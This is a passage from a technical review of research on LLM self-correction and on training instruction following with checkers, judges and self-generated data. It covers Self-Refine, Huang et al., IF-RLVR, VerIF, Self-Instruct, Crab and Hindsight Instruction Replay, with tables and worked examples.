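| GSM8K maths (share solved) | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

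The content of the feedback mattered. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. To test whether the model was simply benefiting from extra attempts, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four independent answers. Human raters still preferred the refined answer to all four.

Maths was the exception, and Madaan and colleagues traced the problem to the feedback. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 4.8 points when an outside signal identified the wrong answers, but didn't improve without that signal. They also read 35 failed refinements from maths and code optimization. The feedback misidentified where the error was in 33% of them and proposed a wrong fix in 61%. The model made a bad revision after good feedback in only 6%.

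Madaan and colleagues also claim that Self-Refine outperforms the trained corrector of Welleck and colleagues. With GPT-3, Self-Refine solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems and the corrector solved 45.9%. But Self-Refine has the model write its solutions as programs, and another method in the same comparison, which has GPT-3 write programs without revising them, solved 52.0%. Most of Self-Refine's advantage therefore probably comes from writing programs.

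### Revision with and without an answer key

Other early reports of self-correction did show large gains on reasoning tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that two of the methods had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They reran the procedure, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer, and answers again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop ends as soon as the answer matches an answer key. In the other, the model decides for itself whether to keep its answer.

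| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The answer key turned a loss into a gain in every row. The change was largest for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning with five options per question, but the key could have produced nearly all of that gain without the model's reviews. Suppose a program started with GPT-3.5's answers and, whenever the key showed an error, made up to two random guesses among the remaining options. It would fix half of the wrong answers and reach 87.9%.

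A little algebra shows why a key makes such a difference. Suppose a share $p$ of first answers is right, and revision repairs a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $d$ of the right ones. Accuracy after revision is

$$p(1-d)+(1-p)\,c$$

so revision helps only if $(1-p)\,c$ is greater than $p\,d$. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, a model that spoils just 1% of its right answers has to repair 21% of its wrong ones to break even. The answer key sets $d$ to zero, and from then on revision can only help. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. SCoRe's gain on MATH fits the same account, since most of it came from spoiling fewer right answers.

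Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the review request, in case the first was poor, but none improved accuracy. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 91.5% to between 90.0% and 91.0%, but it answered only 200 questions, so its smallest drop is one question. For the stronger models, there is better evidence that revision failed to help than that it did harm. All of these models date from 2023, and researchers have since tested newer ones, including in 2026.

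### Spending the same effort elsewhere

Revision takes several model calls, so a fair comparison gives the alternative the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, and answer again. The alternative was self-consistency, which samples independent answers and takes a majority vote. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer. With six answers, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

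Debate differs from a single model revising its own work, and the debate result doesn't carry over to models trained to revise. Kumar and colleagues found that their trained model gained more from revising 16 solutions than from voting among 32. Voting also doesn't work for letters, because no two letters to Ms Okafor will match. The equivalent for constraints is to sample several letters and keep one that passes a checker, but this requires the check the model was supposed to do without.

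The most relevant retest for constraints used Self-Refine's keyword task. The original prompts made it clear only at the feedback stage that the answer had to include all the given words. Huang and colleagues added a sentence to the first prompt asking for "a reasonable paragraph" that includes all the words. ChatGPT's first answers then covered 81.8% of the words, above the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after refinement. When Huang and colleagues applied Self-Refine's correction prompts to these answers, coverage fell to 75.1%.

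So most of the original gain seems to have come from telling the model what the task was. Some of the improvement may come from the extra room in a paragraph, since Madaan and colleagues describe the task as writing a sentence, but that wouldn't explain the drop after revision. Over seven calls, the model lost keywords it had already included.

### When self-correction works

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, similarly concludes that models can generally repair an answer when they receive reliable feedback, and that the bottleneck is producing that feedback. It found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks, but it identifies three conditions under which correction works.

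Reliable outside feedback is the most common of these. A program that runs code can report which test failed, and a search engine can find a page that contradicts a claim. Training on a lot of data also works, but most of the supervised methods in the survey used more than 100,000 examples of feedback, written by people or by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning doesn't need written feedback but requires a way to score answers.

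The remaining condition is that checking an answer is much easier than writing it. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check the names one at a time, which is easier than producing the list. Kamoi and colleagues put keyword tasks in this group too, because it is easy to check whether a word is present. They consider such tasks equivalent to ones where the model has a strong outside tool.

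That last step is doubtful for keywords, because a model may do poorly at a check that is trivial for a program. On Self-Refine's keyword task, coverage fell after revision. The experiment by Yakovleva and colleagues also supports this doubt: Qwen3-32B missed most violations of constraints that a few lines of code can check. The equivalence would hold if the model ran the code.

Kamoi and colleagues also explain why published results had looked so much better. To show that a model can improve its own answers, a study has to start from the best first answers that the model could have given with the same resources. They found several ways in which studies broke this rule:

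- Some used the correct answers to decide which responses to revise.
- Some gave weak instructions for the first answer and full ones for the revision. For some tasks, Self-Refine's first prompt even contained examples with the wrong target labels.
- Some let the model search for facts only when revising, although a search could also have improved the first answer.
- Some fine-tuned the corrector more heavily than the model that wrote the drafts. The survey puts Welleck and colleagues in this group.

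A system that breaks this rule may still be useful to users if it gives better answers than other methods do with the same amount of computation, whatever the reason for the improvement. But few of the studies compared their systems with strong alternatives such as voting, or sampling several answers and ranking them. The survey also recommends that researchers directly measure how often the model detects its errors, to distinguish failures to notice an error from failures to fix it.

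Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that revision may help with style or safety, because a model may be able to tell that a response is inappropriate even if it can't find an error in its algebra. By that argument, a warm tone might be easier for a model to review than a word count.

They also point out that an answer key is of little practical use, since anyone who has the answers doesn't need the model. This objection doesn't apply to hard constraints. A program can count the words in a letter to Ms Okafor without having a correct letter to compare it with, so it can check the response to every new request. Developers can run the program after each draft, or use it during training so that the first draft is more likely to pass.

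### IF-RLVR: checkers as the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues took the second course with IF-RLVR, which applies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to instruction following. They built the training prompts in three steps:

1. Take a request at random from the public data for fine-tuning Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.
2. Attach between one and six constraints. These come from the 25 templates of IFEval, with a wider range of values for details such as word limits, and from 29 new templates that the researchers wrote by hand, each with its own checker.
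3. Consult a list of conflicting constraints to avoid impossible combinations, such as a demand for all capitals with one for all lower case.

Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 such prompts. The reward for an answer to a prompt with $n$ constraints is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,m_i\,w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the reward from the checker for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight. If a passed check earns 1 and every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is the number of constraints met. Unequal weights can separate answers that would otherwise tie. If the keyword in the letter to Ms Okafor has a weight of 2 and the word limit a weight of 1, a letter that is too long but contains "refund" earns 2, and a short letter without the word earns 1. Pyatkin and colleagues trained with GRPO, and a run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

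The main run started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after its DPO stage and raised its IFEval accuracy from 81.1% to 92.2%. Accuracy on length constraints improved most, from 68.6% to 89.3%, and accuracy on keyword constraints rose from 79.3% to 95.4%. Overall accuracy also rose from 74.7% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and from 61.7% to 74.5% for the instruct version of OLMo 2.

These gains came from training on IFEval's own templates, so they show how well a model can learn constraints it practises. Results on the unseen constraints of IFBench are much lower, and training also had side effects on answer quality.

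A checker doesn't guarantee gains of this size. The final Tülu 3 model had already been trained with reinforcement learning that included checkable constraints, but it scored only 82.4%, 1.3 points above the DPO model. The training prompts also seem to matter. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval never combines more than three.

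Prompts with many constraints remain difficult even after this kind of training. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a model trained with ordinary GRPO satisfied every constraint in only about 12% of five-constraint prompts. Changes that keep the training signal from vanishing when correct answers are rare raised this to about 20%.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) proposes learning more from failed answers by changing the request to fit them. If a letter to Ms Okafor is warm and short but lacks the word "refund", the method deletes the keyword constraint from the request. The letter then fully satisfies the new request, and the model can learn from it as a success. This addresses both the sparse rewards of all-or-nothing scoring and the ties that arise under partial credit.

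### The same checkers with DPO

Checkers can also select answers for DPO, and Pyatkin and colleagues compared DPO done this way with GRPO on the same prompts and constraints. The DPO pairs came from five other models' answers. Both methods started from Tülu 3 8B at two stages of its training, and the table gives the resulting accuracy on IFEval.

| Starting model | Before | After DPO with checkers | After GRPO with checkers |
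|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 72.8% | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then general DPO | 81.1% | 79.7% | 89.7% |

GRPO beat DPO by 9 to 10 points from both starting points, and DPO left the stronger model slightly worse. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the view that the outside check produces the improvement, because both methods used the same checkers. In GRPO the checkers were applied to the model's own current answers, while in DPO they were applied to a fixed collection written by other models, which creates the same kind of mismatch that Kumar and colleagues had found in maths.

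The two methods also learned from different prompts. A DPO pair requires at least one fully correct answer, and the five models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. GRPO can learn from a hard prompt if some answers meet more constraints than others. The experiment supports the whole GRPO recipe over this way of building DPO pairs, but it can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the answers it trained on. A DPO run on pairs from the model's own recent answers would help separate the two.

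### VerIF: a judge for the soft constraints

IF-RLVR covers only constraints that a program can check. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to soft constraints in *VERIF* by adding a judge model. Their method, VerIF, checks length, format and keywords with programs, and everything else with QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

The first test measured how often each kind of check picked the better of two answers. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, checkers were right 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, checkers were right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Random choice would score 50%, so ties presumably count as failures. QwQ-32B was especially weak on length and keyword constraints.

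Peng and colleagues built the training data by working backwards from existing answers. Llama 3.1 70B read each answer and listed constraints that it already met, such as its style, and a script derived length limits from the answer's length. These constraints were added to the original request, and they rarely contradict each other because at least one known answer satisfies them all. Qwen2.5-72B then wrote the code for the checkers, and a manual review found almost no errors in it. The resulting dataset had about 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints were soft.

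The checkers give each answer 1 if it meets all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise. The judge does the same for the soft constraints. The reward is the average of the two scores, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The letter to Ms Okafor that is warm but lacks "refund" would earn 0.5.

Peng and colleagues used GRPO to train Tülu 3 8B from its fine-tuned stage, then repeated the run with parts of the check removed. The table shows strict per-prompt accuracy on IFEval, accuracy in the third turn of Multi-IF's multilingual conversations, and the share of CFBench requests on which the model met every constraint.

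| Check used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Checkers for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Checkers for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |
| Checkers for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71% |

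The full check, which uses both code and a judge, scored highest on IFEval, at 84.5%. Accuracy fell to 76.2% without the code and to 74.7% without the judge. The run without the code left the hard constraints out of the reward, so it doesn't show what happens when a judge replaces the code. When QwQ-32B judged the hard constraints as well as the soft ones, accuracy was 81.7%, only 2.8 points below the full method. Even that difference is uncertain, because with 541 prompts each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

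QwQ-32B judged hard constraints poorly in the earlier test, but its verdicts still worked well enough as rewards for training on them. Training averages over very many verdicts, so even verdicts that are often wrong can push the model in the right direction if their errors are not too systematic. This weakens the claim that a check has to be highly reliable, at least when the checker is not the model being trained.

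Surprisingly, training on soft constraints alone improved the IFEval score about as much as training on hard constraints alone, even though IFEval contains only hard constraints. Practice with soft constraints evidently helps a model follow hard ones. The reverse didn't hold in this experiment, since training with checkers alone lowered the CFBench score from 63% to 59%. Peng and colleagues conclude that checking only hard constraints, as the developers of Tülu 3 did, is a poor choice.

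The choice of judge mattered as much as the use of code. IFEval accuracy was 84.5% with QwQ-32B as the judge and 76.9% with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model that doesn't reason at length. Peng and colleagues suggest that judging all of an answer's soft constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning. Since the judge supplies half the reward, its errors may also outweigh correct verdicts from the checkers.

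To understand why checks can help so much, Peng and colleagues measured how often the untrained models succeeded on an IFEval prompt at least once in 64 attempts. The rate was more than 20 points higher than for a single attempt, so the models could already produce many of the right answers but did so too rarely. On this account, the check identifies good answers among those the model already writes, rather than adding a new skill, and training makes those answers more frequent.

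### Who supplies the check

The main reply to these arguments is that for many constraints, nobody can write a check. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many requirements in real requests have no easy test, and that a collection limited to checkable ones can seem contrived. The gains from training are also concentrated in constraints that are easy to check. In the *MDP-GRPO* experiments, training raised scores on format, punctuation and length constraints close to the maximum but did little for constraints that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language.

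Where checks exist, people or stronger models have usually provided them, so if the checks produce the gains, much of the credit belongs to those people or models. Researchers wrote the 29 new templates and checkers of IF-RLVR by hand. VerIF trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters using a 70-billion-parameter model for the constraints, a 72-billion-parameter model for the code and a 32-billion-parameter model for the verdicts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a more recent open training recipe, begins with a hand-written pool of constraints, which the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 combines into 14,000 prompts with two to six constraints each.

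For hard constraints, that contribution is small relative to its effect. Fewer than 60 templates, each with a short program, were enough for the tens of thousands of prompts in IF-RLVR, and the programs can score any number of answers with almost no compute. Checking soft constraints takes more compute because the judge has to read every answer. In VerIF's training runs, QwQ-32B occupied eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds per batch, roughly 80% of the total time.

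Peng and colleagues reduced the computation needed for judging by training a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. It ran on one GPU and took about 120 seconds per batch. The model trained with this judge reached 80.0% on IFEval, compared with 77.1% when the same small judge had not been trained on the verdicts and 84.5% when QwQ-32B was the judge. The smaller judge thus kept most of the benefit, but its standards came from QwQ-32B.

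## The case that a model can write its own training instructions

A checker can score a response only after somebody has made a request. The training runs described so far drew tens of thousands of requests from existing collections. Writing new ones by hand is slow, and people tend to come up with the same familiar tasks. A third group of researchers thinks that a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, can write them instead. The text it learned from describes many tasks and shows them being carried out, so with a few examples to imitate, the model can write the training data that teaches it to follow instructions.

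### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tested this idea on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each consisting of an instruction and one worked example. GPT-3 then produced the rest of the data in four steps:

1. Write new instructions. The prompt lists eight existing instructions under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and GPT-3 continues the list. Six of the eight are human seeds and two come from GPT-3's earlier output, which adds variety.
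2. Sort them. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. The prompt includes 31 seed instructions with the right decision for each.
3. Write examples. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input (if the task needs one) and then the output. For classification tasks, it writes the possible answers first and then an input to match each one.
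4. Filter the results, mainly to remove near-duplicates.

The reversed order in step 3 corrects a bias. When GPT-3 wrote the input first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote a grammatical sentence. A model trained on such examples could learn to answer "correct" every time.

The filter compares each new instruction with all existing ones using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. For two texts of $m$ and $n$ words, the usual form is

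$$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Take "Write a warm letter to a customer whose parcel is late" and "Write an apology letter to a customer whose order is late". Both have 11 words, and they share the sequence "write letter to a customer whose is late", which has eight. The score is 16/22, or 0.73. Self-Instruct rejects an instruction that scores 0.7 or more against any existing one, so the second would not enter the pool. But "Tell a customer in a few kind words that the parcel is late" scores only 0.42 against the first and would get in, although it asks for nearly the same thing. The filter removes near-copies and lets paraphrases through.

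Further rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, outputs that merely repeat the input, and examples that give different outputs for the same input. After filtering, Wang and colleagues had 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, at a cost of about $600. They fine-tuned the same GPT-3 model on this data, varying the prompt layout so that the model wouldn't depend on any one format.

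### What GPT-3 learned from its own data

The first test was Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language-processing tasks with short reference answers. Wang and colleagues used 119 tasks that the model had not trained on and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by their ROUGE-L overlap with the references. InstructGPT-001 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human demonstrations. T0 is a smaller model that other researchers trained on PromptSource, a public collection of human-written instruction data. "T0 data" in the table means a sample from that collection.

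| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own data (Self-Instruct) | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on the benchmark's own training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own data and the benchmark's training tasks | 51.6 |

The rise from 6.8 to 39.9 overstates how much more the model could do. Without instruction training, GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have, which greatly lowers a ROUGE-L score. A perfect five-word answer followed by 200 unnecessary words scores 10/210, or about 5 out of 100. T5-LM, which also had no instruction training and is one-sixteenth the size, scored 25.7. Some of GPT-3's gain must therefore come from learning to answer and then stop. The near tie with InstructGPT-001 is more impressive, since that model had learned from human demonstrations.

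The second test used 252 new instructions closer to what users ask for, such as writing emails or code. Two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. When answers with at most minor errors were counted as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5 percentage points of InstructGPT-001 and did much better than GPT-3 trained on public instruction datasets. OpenAI's later versions, InstructGPT-002 and 003, were clearly stronger. The same research group wrote the seeds and this test, which may have helped the Self-Instruct model slightly. On average, the seeds' wording overlapped more with the nearest instruction in this test (0.34) than with the nearest one in Super-NaturalInstructions (0.21).

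More data helped only up to a point. Performance on the 252 instructions almost levelled off after 16,000 generated instructions, and performance on Super-NaturalInstructions almost levelled off after a few hundred.

### How flawed data can still help

One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 instructions with one example each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had a correct output. Only 54% were right in every part. In one of the errors, GPT-3 answered the instruction "What is your salary?" with a piece of Python code.

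Wang and colleagues suggest that the flawed examples were still useful because most had the right format or were partly correct. If they are right, fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to recognise the kind of task it has received and what an answer looks like, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. The errors vary from example to example, so their effects partly cancel out, but nearly all the examples show an answer that addresses the instruction and then ends.

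Two facts fit this. GPT-3 wrote all the data except the seeds, so the data it wrote can hardly have contained knowledge it lacked. Performance on Super-NaturalInstructions also levelled off early, which makes sense if the model mainly had to learn to give short, well-formed answers there.

Correct answers do matter, however. When Wang and colleagues had InstructGPT-003 rewrite all the outputs, a form of distillation, the model trained on them did 10% better on the 252 instructions. The rewritten answers may also have been clearer and more complete, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from correctness. The original result also doesn't show that the model learned anything from the flawed examples, because the 54% that were valid throughout, about 44,500 examples, may have been enough by themselves. A direct test would train one model on valid examples and another on equally well-formed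 examples with wrong answers.

The explanation is less reassuring for constraints. Suppose GPT-3 writes the instruction "describe the sea in at most 20 words" and answers it in 35 words. The answer has the right format and may be sensible, but training on it teaches the model to ignore word limits. If the model usually errs by writing too much, these errors don't cancel out.

### Better answers for generated instructions

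One remedy is to guide the model while it answers. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) did this with LLaMA 65B, another model without instruction training. The researchers generated requests with Self-Instruct's seeds and 20 more prompts about questions that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events. The prompt for each request contained 16 principles and five worked examples, and the model noted which principles applied before it answered. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the answers alone, so that it would answer the same way without the principles in its prompt. A last round of training made its answers longer.

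All this required people to write fewer than 300 lines. Sun and colleagues report that on several benchmarks the resulting model, Dromedary, outperformed Text-Davinci-003 (also called InstructGPT-003) and Alpaca, which was trained on Text-Davinci-003's outputs. But the principles concern general qualities such as candour and step-by-step reasoning, and they give the model no practice at meeting an exact length or format.

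The other remedy is to start from answers that are already good. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took theirs from the web, on the assumption that many passages there would be good replies to some request, if only one knew the request. A passage on Art Deco jewellery, for example, became the answer to "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The procedure also starts from LLaMA:

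1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on 3,200 human-written pairs in reverse, so that it reads an answer and predicts the instruction.
2. Run this copy on 502,000 passages from web pages to give each one an instruction.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate each new pair on a five-point scale.
4. Train a new model on the seeds and the best-rated pairs, and use it to rate all the pairs again. Train the final model on the seeds and its selection.

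With a threshold of 4.5, the final selection had 41,821 pairs. Li and colleagues named the resulting model Humpback and tested it on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of Text-Davinci-003. GPT-4 preferred the 65-billion-parameter Humpback 83.7% of the time. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from the collection that supplied the seeds, won 71.8%, and LIMA, trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, won 62.7%. Length may account for part of this lead, since the selected web passages were about 55% longer than the seed answers. A later version of AlpacaEval adjusts for length.

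Adding more web pairs kept improving the model when the pairs were selected, but didn't improve it at all without selection. Self-Instruct succeeded with flawed data, possibly because its flaws were of a different kind. GPT-3's bad examples still looked like replies to an instruction, and a passage from a web page often doesn't. The selection step also let many bad pairs through. In a test set of 250 pairs, a human expert judged 20% to be good. Among the pairs that the improved model selected, 52% were good, close to the 54% in Self-Instruct.

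Li and colleagues also provide evidence on whether such training adds knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, LLaMA 65B scored 54.8% when given only the question, and training raised this to 59.0%. But the untrained model reached 63.4% when its prompt included five solved questions. Training therefore improved the score less than adding the solved questions did, as one would expect if it mostly taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

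### What general instruction data leave out

Humpback gave poor answers to instructions that asked for specific formats, such as pictures made of text characters. Such formats are rare in web text, and data from Self-Instruct have a related gap. The average generated instruction has 16 words and the average output 19, too short to give much practice with a 200-word limit or a complicated layout. Of the 20 generated tasks that Wang and colleagues list as representative, only a handful constrain the form of the answer, with requirements like "at least 10 sentences", and none combines a length limit with a keyword and a format. When they asked the trained model to turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration, it returned the sentence almost unchanged.

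One way to fill this gap is to start with an answer and then write constraints that describe it, so the answer meets them. The more obvious method is to add constraints to existing requests and have a strong model answer them. But strong models break constraints too, so the resulting data contain the errors that the training is meant to correct.

### Constraint back-translation

Any text satisfies many constraints that nobody asked for. A blog post on French cuisine has a certain length, tone and set of terms. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) turned such properties into requirements in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*.

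The researchers took 4,500 answers of more than 300 words from four public instruction datasets. Llama 3 70B Instruct read each request and answer, listed constraints that the answer already met, and then checked its own list. For six kinds of constraint, including length, keywords and punctuation, the researchers used short programs instead. If an answer has 320 words, the program might add "more than 300 words but fewer than 350". Each training example received six to eight constraints at random. The resulting dataset, Crab, has 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 constraints each. Peng and colleagues later built VerIF's training requests in the same way.

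Crab can also train a model in the opposite direction, to read a request and an answer and name the constraints. With $x$ for the request, $c$ for the constraints and $y$ for the answer, the combined loss is

$$-\alpha\log P_\theta(y\mid x,c)-(1-\alpha)\log P_\theta(c\mid x,y)$$

Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 for 70% of the training and to 1 for the rest, so on Crab's examples the model spent most of its training naming constraints and the remainder following them. They also mixed in ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. The table shows Mistral 7B's average across IFEval's four scores and its average across FollowBench's five levels. Conifer is a competing dataset for which GPT-4 wrote the constraints before the answers.

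| Training | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction training | 25.2 | 10.1 |
| Mistral's own instruction training | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Conifer | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| Crab | 54.5 | 43.3 |
| Conifer, then DPO | 55.7 | 50.0 |
| Crab, then DPO | 59.3 | 49.4 |

The jump from 25.2 to 54.5 is weak evidence about the effect of constraints, because the starting model had not learned to follow instructions of any kind. Mistral's own instruction-tuned model did slightly better than the Crab model before DPO. A closer comparison replaced Crab with data in which a model had inferred the whole request, including its constraints, from the answer. A model trained on this data scored 52.7 on IFEval, 1.8 points below the Crab model. Adding constraints to a known request plausibly helps, but the advantage is small, about the size of the uncertainty on a test with 541 prompts.

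More surprisingly, a model trained only to name Crab's constraints, and never to follow them, scored 53.9 on IFEval, within a point of the full method. A model trained without the naming task scored 52.1. These differences are also small, but they suggest that learning to identify which constraints an answer meets is at least as useful as training on the answers themselves.

Working backwards also seems to protect the quality of the writing. Qi and colleagues had Llama 3 70B answer 100 requests with and without their constraints, and GPT-4o gave full marks for qualities such as coherence less often to the constrained answers. Answers that a model wrote freely don't have this problem. On general requests, the Crab model (after DPO) had a length-adjusted win rate of 60.6% against the Conifer model.

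The method can only produce constraints that existing answers satisfy. If no answer in the collection imitates Shakespeare, no training example will include that constraint. This is probably why the Crab model did much worse than Conifer on FollowBench's style constraints. Starting from the constraint has an advantage here, because a researcher can request an imitation of Shakespeare directly.

### Rewriting the request after a failure

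Crab's answers come from a fixed collection, so a model trained on them doesn't learn from its own attempts. *Replay Failures as Successes*, from December 2025, uses the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. Its method, Hindsight instruction Replay (HiR), addresses sparse rewards by deleting the constraints an attempt broke from the request, so that the attempt satisfies the new request.

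Suppose the letter to Ms Okafor has to meet five constraints: a warm tone, at most 50 words, exactly three sentences, no exclamation marks, and the word "refund". The model writes six letters, and none meets all five. HiR selects two of them. One is the letter that offers "your money back", which fails only on the keyword. HiR deletes that constraint, and the new request reads:

"Write a letter to a customer whose parcel is late. Use a warm tone, at most 50 words, exactly three sentences and no exclamation marks."

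The letter gets a reward of 1 for the new request and keeps its 0 for the original, and the update uses both request-letter pairs. Since the letter is the same in both, only the sentence about "refund" can explain the difference in reward. Training makes the letter more likely when the request doesn't mention the keyword and less likely when it does, which teaches the model to attend to that part of the request.

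The other selected letter might include "refund" but run to 64 words, so HiR would delete the word limit. Between them, the two replays satisfy all five constraints. If none of the six letters had included "refund", no replay could have shown the model how to do it.

To choose which failures to replay, HiR gives each answer $y$ the score

$$F(y)=H(y)+\lambda\,\frac{k_y}{n}$$

where $k_y$ is the number of constraints met out of $n$. $H(y)$ is the entropy of the model's predictions summed over the answer, which is high when the model was unsure what to write. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step. Take a letter that meets four of the five constraints with an entropy of 20, and a less predictable one that meets two with an entropy of 24. At the start they score 21.6 and 24.8, so HiR prefers the unusual letter. After 50 steps $\lambda$ is about 22.9, the scores are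 38.3 and 33.2, and HiR prefers the more compliant one.

The researchers trained three small models on about 17,000 requests with at least five constraints each. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a model met every constraint. Both baselines use reinforcement learning, one with an all-or-nothing reward and the other with partial credit. "Random replay" is HiR without the scoring rule.

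| Model and benchmark | Before | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Random replay | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CFBench | 31.3 | 39.2 | 38.9 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CFBench | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
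| Qwen3 4B, CFBench | 67.5 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 72.5 | 73.2 |

HiR came first in every row, and it also beat partial credit by about 4 points on IFBench. The all-or-nothing baseline is the clearest test of what replay adds, because HiR uses the same kind of reward. Random replay beat that baseline in all six rows, by 0.2 to 3.3 points, and the scoring rule added another 0.7 to 3.7. Any one of these gaps could be partly luck, but the pattern holds across three models. The exception among the seven benchmarks was FollowBench, where Qwen2.5 7B scored higher with DPO on answers from GPT-5 (66.7) than with HiR (65.1).

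DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft constraints both in training and in testing, so the models may have learned some of that judge's preferences along with the constraints. This matters more for CFBench than for IFEval, which has only hard constraints.

HiR needs no new requests from people or from a stronger model, since it only deletes parts of existing ones. But a judge must check the response against every constraint to determine which parts to delete. If the judge wrongly marks a cold letter as warm, the rewritten request keeps the warmth constraint, and the model earns a full reward for a letter that violates it. Other methods, such as AutoIF and SEIF, try to have the model supply the checks as well.

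## The case that a model can also write its own checks and rewards

In IF-RLVR, researchers wrote the programs that decide whether an answer meets its constraints. VerIF and HiR relied on larger models for the constraints that need judgment. A fourth group thinks the model in training can do this job itself. Judging looks easier than writing, because the writer of the letter to Ms Okafor has to meet every constraint at once, while a judge can check them one at a time. The model can also judge the same letter several times and take the majority verdict. VerIF showed that training can tolerate some wrong verdicts.

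### AutoIF: checkers that the model writes and tests

The most cautious way to use a model's judgment is to have it write programs and let the programs do the checking. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, did this with a method called AutoIF. It starts from 36 constraints that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "Use only questions to form your reply", and has five steps:

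1. The model reads the seed constraints and writes new ones. Its prompt asks for requirements on format that a Python function can easily check.
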